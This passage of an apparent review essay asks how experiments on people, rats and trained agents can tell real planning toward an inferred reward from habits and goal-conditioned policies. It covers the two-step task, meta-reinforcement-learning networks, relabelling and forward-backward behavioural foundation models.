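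They did not include a model that reuses solutions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the gem game. The market had only four paths, and an agent that stored the fruit along every path it had tried could score those paths for a new animal much as the planner does. The training was also very different. Six trials leave little time for any path to become an established solution, whereas participants in the gem game had seen the same two cities turn out best for at least 32 trials. People may plan while they are still learning their way around and reuse solutions once those have worked repeatedly. De Cothi and colleagues suggested something similar for their maze.

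### Making the two models come apart

Experimenters could rule out poor knowledge of the untrained cities by teaching people all twelve gem numbers before the test and checking that they could recite them. If people still preferred cities 1 and 4, they would be ignoring options they knew were better. The untrained cities should also be better by a larger margin, because Hall-McMaster and colleagues accept that people might have considered all four cities if there had been more to gain.

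Response times could also help distinguish fresh planning from reuse. *NiceWebRL* (2025), a paper on software for running such experiments, describes a study in which people reused a familiar path to reach a new goal, and their response times suggested a stored solution more than planning on the spot. Response times would reveal little in the gem game, because participants saw the prices at least five seconds before the cities appeared and could have finished any planning before timing began.

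A task with several steps would show whether people use stored predictions or plan with a partial map. Suppose a route learned in training passes one mine with 40 gems and another with 80. An agent with successor features stores the route's total of 120 (ignoring discounting), while a planner stores the number at each mine. Hall-McMaster and colleagues propose asking people about the individual stops. Someone who knows that the route yields 120 gems but can't say where they come from is probably not planning with a map of the route.

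## The two-step choice task: habits that look like planning

In the gem game, participants knew which city each choice would take them to. In the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, the first choice only makes one destination more likely than the other. The task has become researchers' main tool for telling planning from habit, which they do by using the occasional arrivals at the less likely destination. But some agents that never look ahead make much the same choices as planners, so choosing like a planner is weaker evidence of an inferred desire for money than it may seem.

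### Repeating a choice after a surprise

Each trial starts with a choice between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* on 70 per cent of trials and to state *b* on the rest, and action B does the reverse. Each state has its own two options, and the participant chooses one and gets either a reward or nothing. The reward probabilities of the four final options drift separately between 0.25 and 0.75, so participants have to keep learning. The 70 and 30 per cent probabilities of reaching each state stay fixed.

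Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose every final option has an estimated value of 0.5, and the participant chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward. With a learning rate of one half, the chosen option in *b* is now worth 0.75. A planner values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it switches to B. A simple model-free agent credits the reward to A. It now values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5, so it repeats A.

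Researchers therefore measure how often participants repeat their first choice on the next trial. A model-free agent repeats it more often after a reward, whichever transition occurred. A reward makes a planner more likely to repeat it after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. This interaction between reward and transition is the standard signature of planning.

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. The standard model gives planned values a weight *w* and model-free values a weight of 1 − *w*, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) applied the same reasoning to a language model, presenting the task as text, and concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach.

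### Planning that earns nothing extra

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free agent and a planner, each with the settings that maximized its reward. The model-free agent got a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only which final options were good.

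The first choice matters so little because it only changes the odds of reaching *a* or *b*. If the best options in *a* and *b* give a reward with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, choosing A leads to a reward with probability 0.62 and choosing B with probability 0.58.

Akam and colleagues expected animals to give up a complicated strategy that brought them so little, so they also studied a reduced version. Common transitions occur on 80 per cent of trials, and each state has only one option. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the model-free agent averaged 0.594 rewards per trial and the planner 0.649. Always making the better first choice would give 0.68 and choosing at random 0.5, so the planner achieved 83 per cent of the possible improvement over chance and the model-free agent 52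 per cent.

### How a model-free agent gets the planning signature

In the reduced task, the simple model-free agent also showed the interaction between reward and transition, although it ignores transitions when it learns. The interaction arose because the quality of a choice was correlated with what happened next.

Suppose *a* is the state currently more likely to give a reward. After the correct choice, A, the agent has a 64 per cent chance of a common transition with a reward and a 16 per cent chance of a rare transition without one. Together, these two outcomes follow 80 per cent of correct choices but only 20 per cent of incorrect ones. A planner tends to repeat its choice after either outcome.

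The model-free agent tends to repeat its choice after these trials for a different reason. It is more likely to choose correctly when it already values one action much more than the other, so on average it starts these trials with a stronger preference for the action it takes. One more outcome often isn't enough to reverse that preference, so the interaction reflects what the agent had learned before the trial.

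Researchers can correct for this by adding a regression predictor for whether the choice was correct. With this predictor, the interaction disappeared for the model-free agent and remained for the planner, although it was about a third smaller. When the reward probabilities drifted instead of switching in blocks, a yes-or-no predictor didn't remove the whole effect, so Akam and colleagues had to use one that also measured how much better the correct choice was. The added predictor is correlated with the interaction, so the analysis may need more data to separate them.

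This problem is very small in the original task, where the outcomes are too random to give much information about the choice. Akam and colleagues don't think it affects the published human studies. It matters for animal experiments, which need a larger difference between good and bad choices to keep the animals interested.

### Using the last outcome as a cue

Two other agents still show the planning signature even after the correction. The cue agent uses the place and outcome of the last trial as a signal for what to do next. Through model-free learning, it finds the best action after each of the four possible signals and ends up with a fixed rule. It chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*.

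The table shows one sequence of trials in the reduced task and the action each agent would prefer next. The planner and the simple model-free agent start with all values at 0.5 and have a learning rate of 0.5.

| Trial | Choice | State reached | Outcome | Cue agent's next choice | Planner's next choice | Simple model-free agent's next choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | *b* (rare) | Reward | B | B | A |
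| 2 | B | *a* (rare) | Nothing | B | B | A |
| 3 | B | *b* (common) | Nothing | A | B | A |

The cue agent and the planner agree after the first two trials but differ after the third, because the planner's values still reflect the earlier reward in *b* and the earlier failure in *a*, which the cue agent no longer uses. The planner values *b* at 0.375 and *a* at 0.25, so it slightly prefers B.

The cue agent doesn't need to learn anything when the states swap roles. Whichever state it visits, the outcome points to the correct action 80 per cent of the time, except on the first trial after a swap. This gives it a reward on about 60 per cent of trials, slightly more than the simple model-free agent gets.

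An analysis that includes several past trials can distinguish the cue agent from a planner, because the cue agent's choices depend only on the last trial, while the influence of past trials on a planner's choices fades gradually.

### Inferring which state pays

The latent-state agent uses a longer history. It assumes that one state currently gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and it estimates which is which. A reward in *b* or a failure in *a* multiplies the odds that *b* is the better state by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A reward in *a* or a failure in *b* divides them by 4. In the sequence above, the odds on *b* start even and become 4, 16 and then 4 again (ignoring the small chance of a swap between trials). The agent therefore chooses B after each of the three trials, as the planner does.

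The habit-based agent never works out where an action leads. It follows the rule "choose A if *a* pays and B if *b* pays" and updates only its estimate of which state pays. Its earnings did not differ significantly from the planner's, and an analysis of several past trials gave much the same result for both.

Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices from ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. A person in the original task makes only about 200 choices, probably doesn't follow either model exactly, and may switch between strategies.

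Part of the difference also comes from an arbitrary feature of the planner. It learns about *a* and *b* separately, while the latent-state agent treats evidence that one is more likely to give a reward as evidence that the other is less likely to. A planner that did the same would always prefer the action that usually leads to the state more likely to give a reward, which is the latent-state agent's rule. The two could then differ only in how they make random errors, so more trials of the same task would not show which of them was planning.

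*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which critiques claims about a language model that predicts people's choices, nevertheless states that solving the task requires an internal representation of its transitions. The latent-state agent is a counterexample. As Akam and colleagues point out, it has a simple model of the world, but that model doesn't predict the result of an action.

Akam and colleagues consider it unlikely that most people in the published studies used either strategy. The link between where rewards occur and which action is best becomes clear only after the good state has changed many times, and participants had only a couple of hundred trials. Experimenters had also explained the transitions to them in advance. The strategies are more plausible in animals that train for much longer. There is some evidence that people change with practice too. A demanding second task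 normally disrupts their planning-like choices, but it stops doing so after a lot of practice. Akam and colleagues suggest that practice may replace planning with a latent-state rule.

### How training across tasks produces an in-context learner

The latent-state agent's assumptions were built in, but a neural network can learn similar behaviour by training on many related tasks. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a general method for this.

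The method requires a recurrent network, whose activity at each step feeds into its activity at the next, so that it can carry information forward. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action and the reward that followed. At the start of each episode, the experimenters draw a new task from a family of tasks and clear the network's activity. The network's policy has the form π(a | H), where the history H contains every state, action and reward since the episode began. A model-free algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over many episodes.

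No single action is best in every task, so a network that ignored its history would do poorly. The weights change too slowly to help within an episode. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, they change only between sessions of 500 trials. The network can improve within a session only if its activity records what has worked so far, so training favours weights that produce such activity. After training, the experimenters freeze the weights, and the network still learns each new task from its history.

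Wang and colleagues first tried this with pairs of levers that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. They trained the network on 20,000 pairs, with 100 choices for each. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new pairs than two standard learning algorithms, but more than the best possible strategy. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance.

What the network learns depends on the family of tasks it is trained on. In some families, the two levers' probabilities always added up to 1, so a failure on the left lever was evidence that the right one was better. A network trained on such pairs also did well on pairs with probabilities it hadn't seen in training, as long as they still added up to 1. When the levers were independent, it did worse than a network trained on independent levers, presumably because it kept inferring one lever's probability from the other's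 results.

### Planning signatures in a network with frozen weights

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on a version of the two-step task. The transition probabilities were always 0.75 and 0.25. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better state was chosen at random for each episode. The network showed the planning signature even though they had trained it with a model-free algorithm. They interpreted this cautiously, citing Akam and colleagues' work as a reason for doubt.

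Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) repeated the result with eight separately trained networks, again with their weights frozen at test. Each trial influenced the networks' choices for several trials afterward, as it did in rats, which rules out the cue agent. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the brain learns in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex, which then learns faster through its activity. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* reports related evidence from rats that learned how food at different places ran out and came back. Learning this rule changed the activity of their prefrontal cortex, and with it how the cortex learned values from rewards.

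The two-step task is not enough to support the claim in *Been There, Done That (2018)* that the networks learned model-based control, because the latent-state rule would produce the same pattern. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found that a planner and a latent-state agent fitted their network about equally well, and the small difference in fit disappeared once the planner included the assumption that only one state was good at a time.

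A later analysis favours the latent-state rule. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the task and compared their choice probabilities with those of several models. Planners and latent-state agents fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the networks' probabilities from trial to trial. This match improved as the networks trained longer. The work is a conference abstract, and its result would be stronger evidence if the planners in the comparison also used the fact that only one state gives reward at a time.

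A network trained by the same method can do something closer to planning if the task requires it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a map of 32 states with fixed transitions and shuffled the rewards for each episode. The network received the list of rewards, had five steps to process it and then made five moves. Over a billion reward arrangements were possible, far more than the network could have seen in training. It still performed almost optimally on new ones, and better than an agent using the successor representation. Its predictions of future reward also became more accurate during the five steps before it moved.

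This network receives a new list of rewards each time, so it has no fixed reward. It adapts to unfamiliar rewards, but only in a map whose transitions it learned during training. The obvious next test would be to change the map.

### Making planning worthwhile

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated the original task with many combinations of learning rate and randomness in choice. Agents that planned more did not earn more under any combination. Two later variants of the task had much the same problem. The researchers then designed a version in which planning does earn more, and people relied on planning more in that version than in the original.

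This answers the objection that participants had no reason to plan, and it shows that a low planning score in the original task may reflect a sensible decision not to plan. But raising the reward for planning also raises it for the latent-state rule, which earned as much as planning in the reduced task. Akam and colleagues warn that a bigger difference between good and bad choices also makes it easier to learn which state currently yields rewards.

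One variant that Kool and colleagues examined illustrates the difficulty. It has two starting screens, each with its own pair of options, and both pairs lead deterministically to the same two states. A planner can use a reward it got after starting from one screen to choose better when it starts from the other. A simple model-free agent can't, because it stores separate values for each screen. But a latent-state agent with a rule for each screen also can, because it learns which state gives rewards rather than which option was good.

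### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggested reversing the transitions from time to time, so that A usually leads to *b* and B usually leads to *a*. Suppose *a* is the good state when the transitions reverse. A latent-state agent with its old rule still correctly infers that *a* is the good state and still chooses A. Since A now leads to *b* on 80 per cent of trials, the agent gets a reward on only 32 per cent of them, which is worse than choosing at random. A planner that has noticed the reversal chooses B and gets a reward on 68 per cent. Even the simple model-free agent eventually recovers, because choosing A now produces fewer rewards.

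The planner does have to notice that the transition odds have reversed. It could keep a running estimate of the odds, but if that estimate depends too heavily on the last few trials, the planning signature gets weaker. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a planner that updated its odds very quickly looked more like a model-free agent. Telling participants about the reversal avoids this problem.

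In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 16,000 episodes of 100 trials each on a task in which the transitions sometimes reversed and a cue showed which setting was in force. According to an earlier version, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), they added the cue so that planning and model-free choice would again give their usual patterns. The cue also makes the reversal easier to learn as a habit.

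Their agent has two networks. The first controls its behaviour, and the second learns a simpler version of the first one's policy. With carefully chosen settings, the first network showed the planning signature and the second showed the model-free one. With many other settings, the patterns were mixed, and either network could show either pattern.

A network trained on both settings could show the planning signature without looking ahead. It would need a rule with four entries, where the latent-state agent has two:

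| State that pays | Usual transitions | Reversed transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Choose A | Choose B |
| *b* | Choose B | Choose A |

The network would infer the row from past rewards and read the column from the cue, so Moskovitz and colleagues' results don't show that their network planned. Without the cue, the network would have to infer the column too, by tracking where its choices had led. That is harder, but 1.6 million training trials might well be enough to learn it.

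### Planning that looks like habit

Researchers can also mistake planning for habit. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that people who seem to choose by habit are planning with whole sequences of actions, such as "A, then left". Once they start a sequence, they complete it whichever state they reach.

Suppose someone chooses "A, then left", reaches *b* by a rare transition, presses left and gets a reward. If the only outcomes are money and no money, they may learn that "A, then left" leads to money more often than they thought. They then choose the sequence again, which means repeating A after a rewarded rare transition. A standard analysis would count this as model-free choice, although the person chose the sequence by predicting its outcome.

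Morris and Cushman (2019) noticed in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that this explanation depends on having only two outcomes. They changed the rewards to range from −5 to 5 points. Remembering how often each final option led to each of the eleven amounts would take 44 probabilities, so remembering each option's current value is easier. A large reward for pressing left in *b* then raises that option's value. The sequence most likely to reach it is "B, then left", so someone who plans with sequences should switch to B.

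In two experiments, people still showed the model-free pattern even though action sequences could no longer explain it. There was also separate evidence that they used action sequences. Habit-like choices in the original task can therefore come from either model-free learning or action sequences, and they are weak evidence against the prediction that people want money and plan to get it.

### Which change would expose each agent

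For each agent, the table lists a change that should distinguish it from a planner and shows whether practice with that change would help the agent pass the test. Some of these tests need only an unusual sequence of events, while others need new transitions.

| Agent | Revealing event or change | Would practice with it help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model-free agent | A reward after a rare transition, with the corrected analysis | No, if it stores only one value per action |
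| Cue agent | One failure after several successes in the same state | Only if its cue covers more than one trial |
| Latent-state agent | Reversed transitions | Yes, if it also tracks which transitions are in force |
| Network trained with fixed transitions | Reversed transitions | Yes, as the four-entry rule shows |
| Network trained with reversals | Transitions of a new kind, such as a third state | Probably, with enough variety in training |
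| Planner that uses action sequences | A surprise arrival where the usual second action is wrong | Yes, if it learns to choose the second action separately |

Any change that exposes the last two networks could be added to their training, so a test's result depends on what the subject has practised as well as on the change itself. An experimenter could train subjects with fixed transitions, show them once that A now leads to *b*, and record their next choice before any reward under the new arrangement. A planner would switch immediately, unlike a subject with a fixed latent-state rule.

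The changed-route experiment by Momennejad and colleagues came close to this, and participants made about half of the full adjustment. A fixed rule linking the rewarded state to a starting point would have produced no change. But people have years of experience with changed routes, and a network with comparable training might have adjusted too. Laboratory rats have a shorter and better-documented history, so an immediate switch by rats that had never experienced a reversal would be stronger evidence of planning.

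## Policies that take goals or instructions, compared with learned rewards

The networks in the last section had to identify the rewarded state from recent rewards. A goal-conditioned policy receives its target directly, as a place, a picture or an instruction. If an experiment gives the subject a new goal, this kind of policy is a much stronger alternative to an inferred reward than a copied policy is. Its performance depends on its training and on how much of the new environment it can observe.

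### Learning from goals reached by accident

Relabelling means storing a trajectory under the goal it actually reached. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the bathroom, its actions are still a good example of how to reach the bathroom, so they are stored under that goal.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe the simplest way to train a policy on such data, which is behaviour cloning with the goal as an extra input. The algorithm picks a state *s* and action *a* from a recorded trajectory, takes a later state from the same trajectory as the goal *g*, and adjusts the policy to maximise log π(a|s, g).

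Reinforcement learning can use relabelling too. In hindsight experience replay, the most common version, the agent gets a reward for reaching the relabelled goal, so it learns something even from failures. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that this works because the goal has no effect on the dynamics: the same actions would have led the robot to the bathroom whatever its goal. The method also assumes that a goal is either reached or not, and that each state achieves one identifiable goal. These assumptions hold for goals like "be in the bathroom" but not for ones like "collect as much fruit as possible".

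*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) points out that relabelling is itself a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except the goal, and 0 otherwise, the only goal that can explain a trajectory is the state where it ended. This treats every accident as intended, which is harmless for learning how to reach places but would be a bad way to find out what an animal wants.

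### Routes that no single trajectory covers

Ghugare and colleagues give an example with five states. Some recorded trajectories go from state 2 to state 3, and others go from state 3 to state 4, but none goes from 2 to 4. At test time, the policy starts in state 2 with state 4 as its goal. It was trained to reach state 4 from state 3 but never from state 2, so its training doesn't determine its first action. More data from the same sources wouldn't help, because that pair of start and goal would still be missing.

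Temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each state from the value of the next one, can fill the gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the step from 3 to 4 is worth 1 when the goal is 4, then the step from 2 to 3 is worth 0.9. The agent can learn this even when the two steps come from separate trajectories, which researchers call stitching.

Ghugare and colleagues tested two supervised methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, and found that neither could stitch, even with plenty of data. The training data in a standard stitching benchmark already contained many of the supposedly new pairs, so they built their own datasets. Their remedy is a second kind of relabelling. If the original goal is close to a state on another trajectory, the algorithm replaces the goal with a later state on that trajectory, so the pair (2, 3) becomes (2, 4). This improved the supervised methods by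 up to a factor of 2.5, but it needs a measure of which states are close together.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) also adds stitching, but by building the probability of reaching the goal into supervised training and maximising it, without dynamic programming or a model of the environment.

Long distances can cause the same kind of failure. If the longest training trajectory has 100 steps, ordinary relabelling never produces a goal 150 steps away. A policy that fails on such a goal may be unable to stitch, or just unable to handle goals that far away. An experimenter can tell these apart by testing routes that join short pieces, such as two of 40 steps, so that the whole route is no longer than the longest one in training.

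The same design would work with a rat that has run from A to B and from B to C, but never from A to C. If the rat goes straight from A to C on the first trial, that is evidence against a goal-conditioned policy fitted by plain supervised learning, but not against one trained by temporal-difference learning, which would pass the test without any fixed reward.

### Instructions in simulated houses

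*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward and a policy that both took written instructions. The agent had to carry out instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed" in simulated houses.

Both networks received the instruction and the agent's view in four directions. The reward network output a number, and the policy network output probabilities of actions. The policy also received the agent's orientation and whether it was holding anything. The reward method learned from ten demonstrations per task. The policy had better training data because it learned from the exact probabilities of the best actions.

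There were 1,004 training tasks, 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 tasks in new houses. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| GAIL's classifier used as a reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
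| Inferred reward, learning by trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Inferred reward, trial and error with hints | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

The inferred reward did far better than the policy in new houses, and it also kept more of its training score (54 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the policy). But the policy already did poorly in training, where it completed only 20.7 per cent of the tasks that involved moving an object. In new houses it completed no tasks of that kind. Fu and colleagues suspect that it was difficult to train the policy on so many houses at once.

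The two methods also received different information at test time. The planner had the complete dynamics of the new house and could evaluate the reward at every position before the agent moved. The policy received only the agent's current view and had no memory. If the cup is in another room of an unfamiliar house, more training can't help such a policy work out which way to turn.

When Fu and colleagues removed the map, the inferred reward lost its advantage over the cloned policy. An agent that practised in each new house with the inferred reward completed 8.0 per cent of tasks, about the same as the cloned policy, which had no practice there. Most of this failure came from the difficulty of finding a distant goal by trial and error. Even with a reward network trained directly on the true rewards, the agent completed only 9.2 per cent.

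The hints were extra rewards for moving to states with higher value, and calculating them required the map. They raised the success rate to 57.5 per cent for the network trained on true rewards, but only to 14.9 per cent for the inferred reward. Fu and colleagues think that small errors scattered across the inferred reward misled the agent before it found the goal. A planner with a map can reach the goal despite such errors if the reward there is large enough.

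The experiment therefore shows that an inferred reward is useful to a robot with a map of the house. Testing whether the reward itself transfers better than a policy would require giving the policy the map as well. The study is also old and used small networks and tiny images, so the policy's scores are weak evidence of what an instruction-following policy could do today.

Some later work combines the two. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, learned a reward and a policy together, and relabeled trajectories with new instructions generated by a network. They report beating several baselines by a large margin on a task where an agent follows instructions to navigate photographed buildings.

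### One model for many rewards

A behavioural foundation model is an agent that learns from exploration without rewards and can then produce a policy for whatever reward it is given at test time. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the aim as optimal policies for any reward with little or no further learning. Such a model allows a fairer comparison of copying, goal-reaching and reward inference, because all three can use the same knowledge of the environment.

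The best-known version is the forward-backward model. It gives each state *s* a list of numbers B(s), and each task a list *z* of the same length. For each state, action and task, a third list F(s, a, z) summarises where the agent will go if it takes that action and then pursues the task. Training makes F(s, a, z) · B(s′) match how often the agent later visits s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data.

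Given a reward function *r*, the model sets

z = E[r(s)B(s)],

which is the average of B over the states in the data, weighted by their rewards. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy takes the action with the highest value.

In the two-door example, let B be (1, 0) for the food room and (0, 1) for the empty room, and suppose each room makes up half of the data (we can ignore the spot in front of the doors). The left door always leads to the food and the right door to the empty room, so F is (2, 0) for the left door and (0, 2) for the right. A reward of 2.94 for food gives z = (1.47, 0), so the left door is worth 2.94 and the right door 0. If the experimenter then puts something worth 5 in the empty room, z becomes (1.47, 2.5), the right door is worth 5, and the agent goes right without any new training.

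This model is more flexible than the successor representation in the tests on people. That representation predicted the future under one old policy, so it missed a new payoff on a branch that the policy avoided. Here, F depends on the task, so a well-trained model predicts what it would do when pursuing the new reward. The changed-payoff tests that distinguished the successor representation from a planner would therefore not distinguish this model from a planner.

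The model's lists limit which rewards it can represent. For example, if B were the same for both rooms, no reward could make the agent prefer one room to the other. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls the linear link between rewards and tasks a core limitation, and loosens that link by letting the finer details of a task's description depend on the coarser ones.

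### Copying, goals and rewards inside one model

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, used forward-backward models to imitate experts on 21 tasks in a maze and with three simulated walking robots. They had trained each expert on a fixed reward, and gave the imitator a single demonstration. The model had learned its environment beforehand from undirected exploration. Imitating the expert then meant choosing *z*, which they did in several ways:

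- **Copying** searches for the *z* whose policy makes the expert's actions most likely.
- **Inferring a reward** puts a reward on every state the expert visited, which makes *z* the average of B over those states.
- **Following goals** aims for the state the expert reached ten steps later, and updates *z* at every step.

The table gives the true reward each method earned, as a percentage of what the expert earned.

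| Environment | Copying | Inferred reward | Following goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 76.5 | 69.9 | 88.6 |
| Walker | 67.4 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Cheetah | 44.4 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| Quadruped | 76.4 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 68.8 | 76.6 |

Overall, copying and inferring a reward did about equally well, although the reward was clearly better on the cheetah and copying was better in the maze. Ordinary behaviour cloning, without the pretrained model, scored only 30.9. The pretrained model therefore improved copying by about 37 points, while replacing copying with an inferred reward added less than one. This fits the earlier suspicion that part of the reward methods' advantage came from knowing the dynamics.

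Two features of the design make the methods more alike. The copier can only choose among policies that the model trained to be nearly optimal for some reward, so it already assumes that the expert is pursuing one. The inferred reward is also crude. If an animal walks down a corridor to reach food, this method rewards the corridor as well as the food, and an agent replanning in a new building might look for a corridor. A method that inferred the reward that best explains the animal's choices might transfer better, but Pirotta and colleagues tested all the methods only in the environment where the model had learned.

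The success of goal-following is less impressive as a prediction because the method needs the expert's position ten steps later as an input. It can't predict what an animal will do in an experiment that hasn't been run. It also can't continue past the end of the demonstration. When Pirotta and colleagues changed the starting states, its lead over the other methods disappeared.

The one advantage of goal-following is that it can imitate an expert with no fixed reward. In another test, the demonstration was a sequence of yoga poses, with a new pose every 100 steps. No single reward for states explains why the expert leaves a pose it has just held, so only goal-following methods could be used. The forward-backward model scored 49.5, and a goal-conditioned policy trained with hindsight experience replay scored 50.8. A perfect score was impossible because the demonstration jumped instantly from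 one pose to the next. The goal-conditioned policy also did well on the original 21 tasks, scoring 72.3.

### A simulated human body

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model to control a simulated human body. They added about 29 hours of recorded human movement to the training and rewarded the policies for visiting states that appear in the recordings. The table compares their model with agents trained separately for each task.

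| Test | Pretrained model | Larger pretrained model | Agents trained for each task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score on 45 rewards | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
| Reached a given pose (50 poses) | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Followed an unseen recorded movement | 83% | 84% | 94% |

A single model therefore handled new rewards, new goals and new movements, but it performed well below the specialised agents on rewards and goals. It did worst on tasks very different from its recordings, such as movements on the ground.

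A planner with privileged access to the dynamics scored 178.5 on the rewards, about the same as the larger pretrained model. It needed at least half an hour to compute ten seconds of movement, while the smaller pretrained model needed about 12 seconds. Replanning with the right reward and dynamics is simple in a maze with 20 states, but when controlling a human body, the result also depends on how good the planner is.

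Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare videos of their pretrained model and of the agents trained for each reward. The specialised agents earned more reward, but the viewers judged that both completed the tasks about equally often. The viewers rated the pretrained model as more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialised agent in 4 per cent.

A reward for moving forwards doesn't specify how the arms should swing, so an agent that maximises it may swing them in a way no person would. The recordings supplied this missing detail. The viewers judged how natural the movement looked, and nobody compared it with what a particular person did. Still, the result suggests that even if we knew what a person wanted, we would predict their movements better with some record of how people usually move.

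### When the body or the layout changes

These models can handle new goals and rewards because they are trained for many values of *z*. When the dynamics change, they make errors, as the successor representation does, because F still describes the old environment.

One response is to choose *z* more cautiously. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, trained forward-backward models in one environment and then changed properties such as gravity, body mass, friction and motor strength. Their method chooses the *z* that imitates the expert best in the worst case, allowing for new dynamics that make some demonstrated states more common and others rarer.

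The ordinary imitation method lost the most reward as the changes grew, and the cautious methods lost less in most settings. The cautious methods performed slightly worse when nothing had changed. As with RIME in the small artificial environments, the chosen policy received no information about the new dynamics, so it could tolerate a change but couldn't adjust to it. The experts' demonstrations also came from a pretrained model of this kind, which made them easier for such models to imitate than an animal's behavior would be.

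One of their proofs shows why a policy's tolerance for changes in dynamics has limits. If the dynamics change by at most ε at each step, the distribution of states that the policy visits can change by up to γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a change of 1 per cent per step gives a bound of 0.99, where 1 would mean visiting entirely different states. The actual change is usually much smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out a very large one.

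Training on several environments doesn't help by itself. Bobrin and Zisman found that an ordinary forward-backward model trained this way averages over the environments' different futures. If the door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, the resulting policy may suit neither. In two maze environments, the model did no better than moving at random. To address this, they added a network that estimates the current dynamics from a short stretch of experience.

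The table shows why the model has to estimate the dynamics, rather than just take the environment's identity as an input. The first test used randomly generated mazes, and the second used a simulated ant walking in wind from different directions. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Familiar mazes | New mazes | Familiar winds | New winds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forward-backward model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 |
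| Model given a label for each environment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 |
| Best model that estimates the dynamics | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 |

The labelled model did best in familiar environments and worst in new ones, because a new label doesn't show where the walls are or which way the wind blows. In a single test in an unfamiliar environment, policies that receive information about the dynamics would seem to transfer very badly or fairly well, depending on the form of that information.

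The model that estimates the dynamics is similar to the rival model that the experiments with small artificial environments did not include. Its performance improved quickly up to about 25 training environments and then hardly at all, so adding more environments of the same kind may not close the remaining gap in new mazes. It also needed about 100 steps of random exploration in each new environment before it could act well.

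Bobrin and Zisman gave their models the reward for each test, so they didn't compare the models with a reward inferred from behaviour. For a fair comparison, both methods would need the same demonstrations and the same 100 steps of exploration. The reward method would then have to plan with an incomplete map of the new maze, as an animal would. If it still did better in new mazes, knowing the true dynamics couldn't explain its advantage.

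## Predicting people's choices in new experiments: a fine-tuned language model and utility models

Researchers judged the pretrained models in the last section mostly by the reward they earned. In two other projects, researchers trained models on human choices and tested how well they predicted people's choices in new experiments. The results seem to conflict. In psychology, a language model that stores no reward function predicted people better than specialised models did, even in some experiments outside its training data. In economics, models with a fixed utility function predicted new groups of people more reliably than flexible machine-learning algorithms did. The projects differed in how varied the training data were and in what changed between training and testing, which may explain much of the conflict.

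### A language model trained on 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. Its training dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions, then listing what the participant saw, chose and received. In the two-step task, for example, a transcript gives the two spaceships on offer, the key the participant pressed, the planet they reached and the treasure they found.

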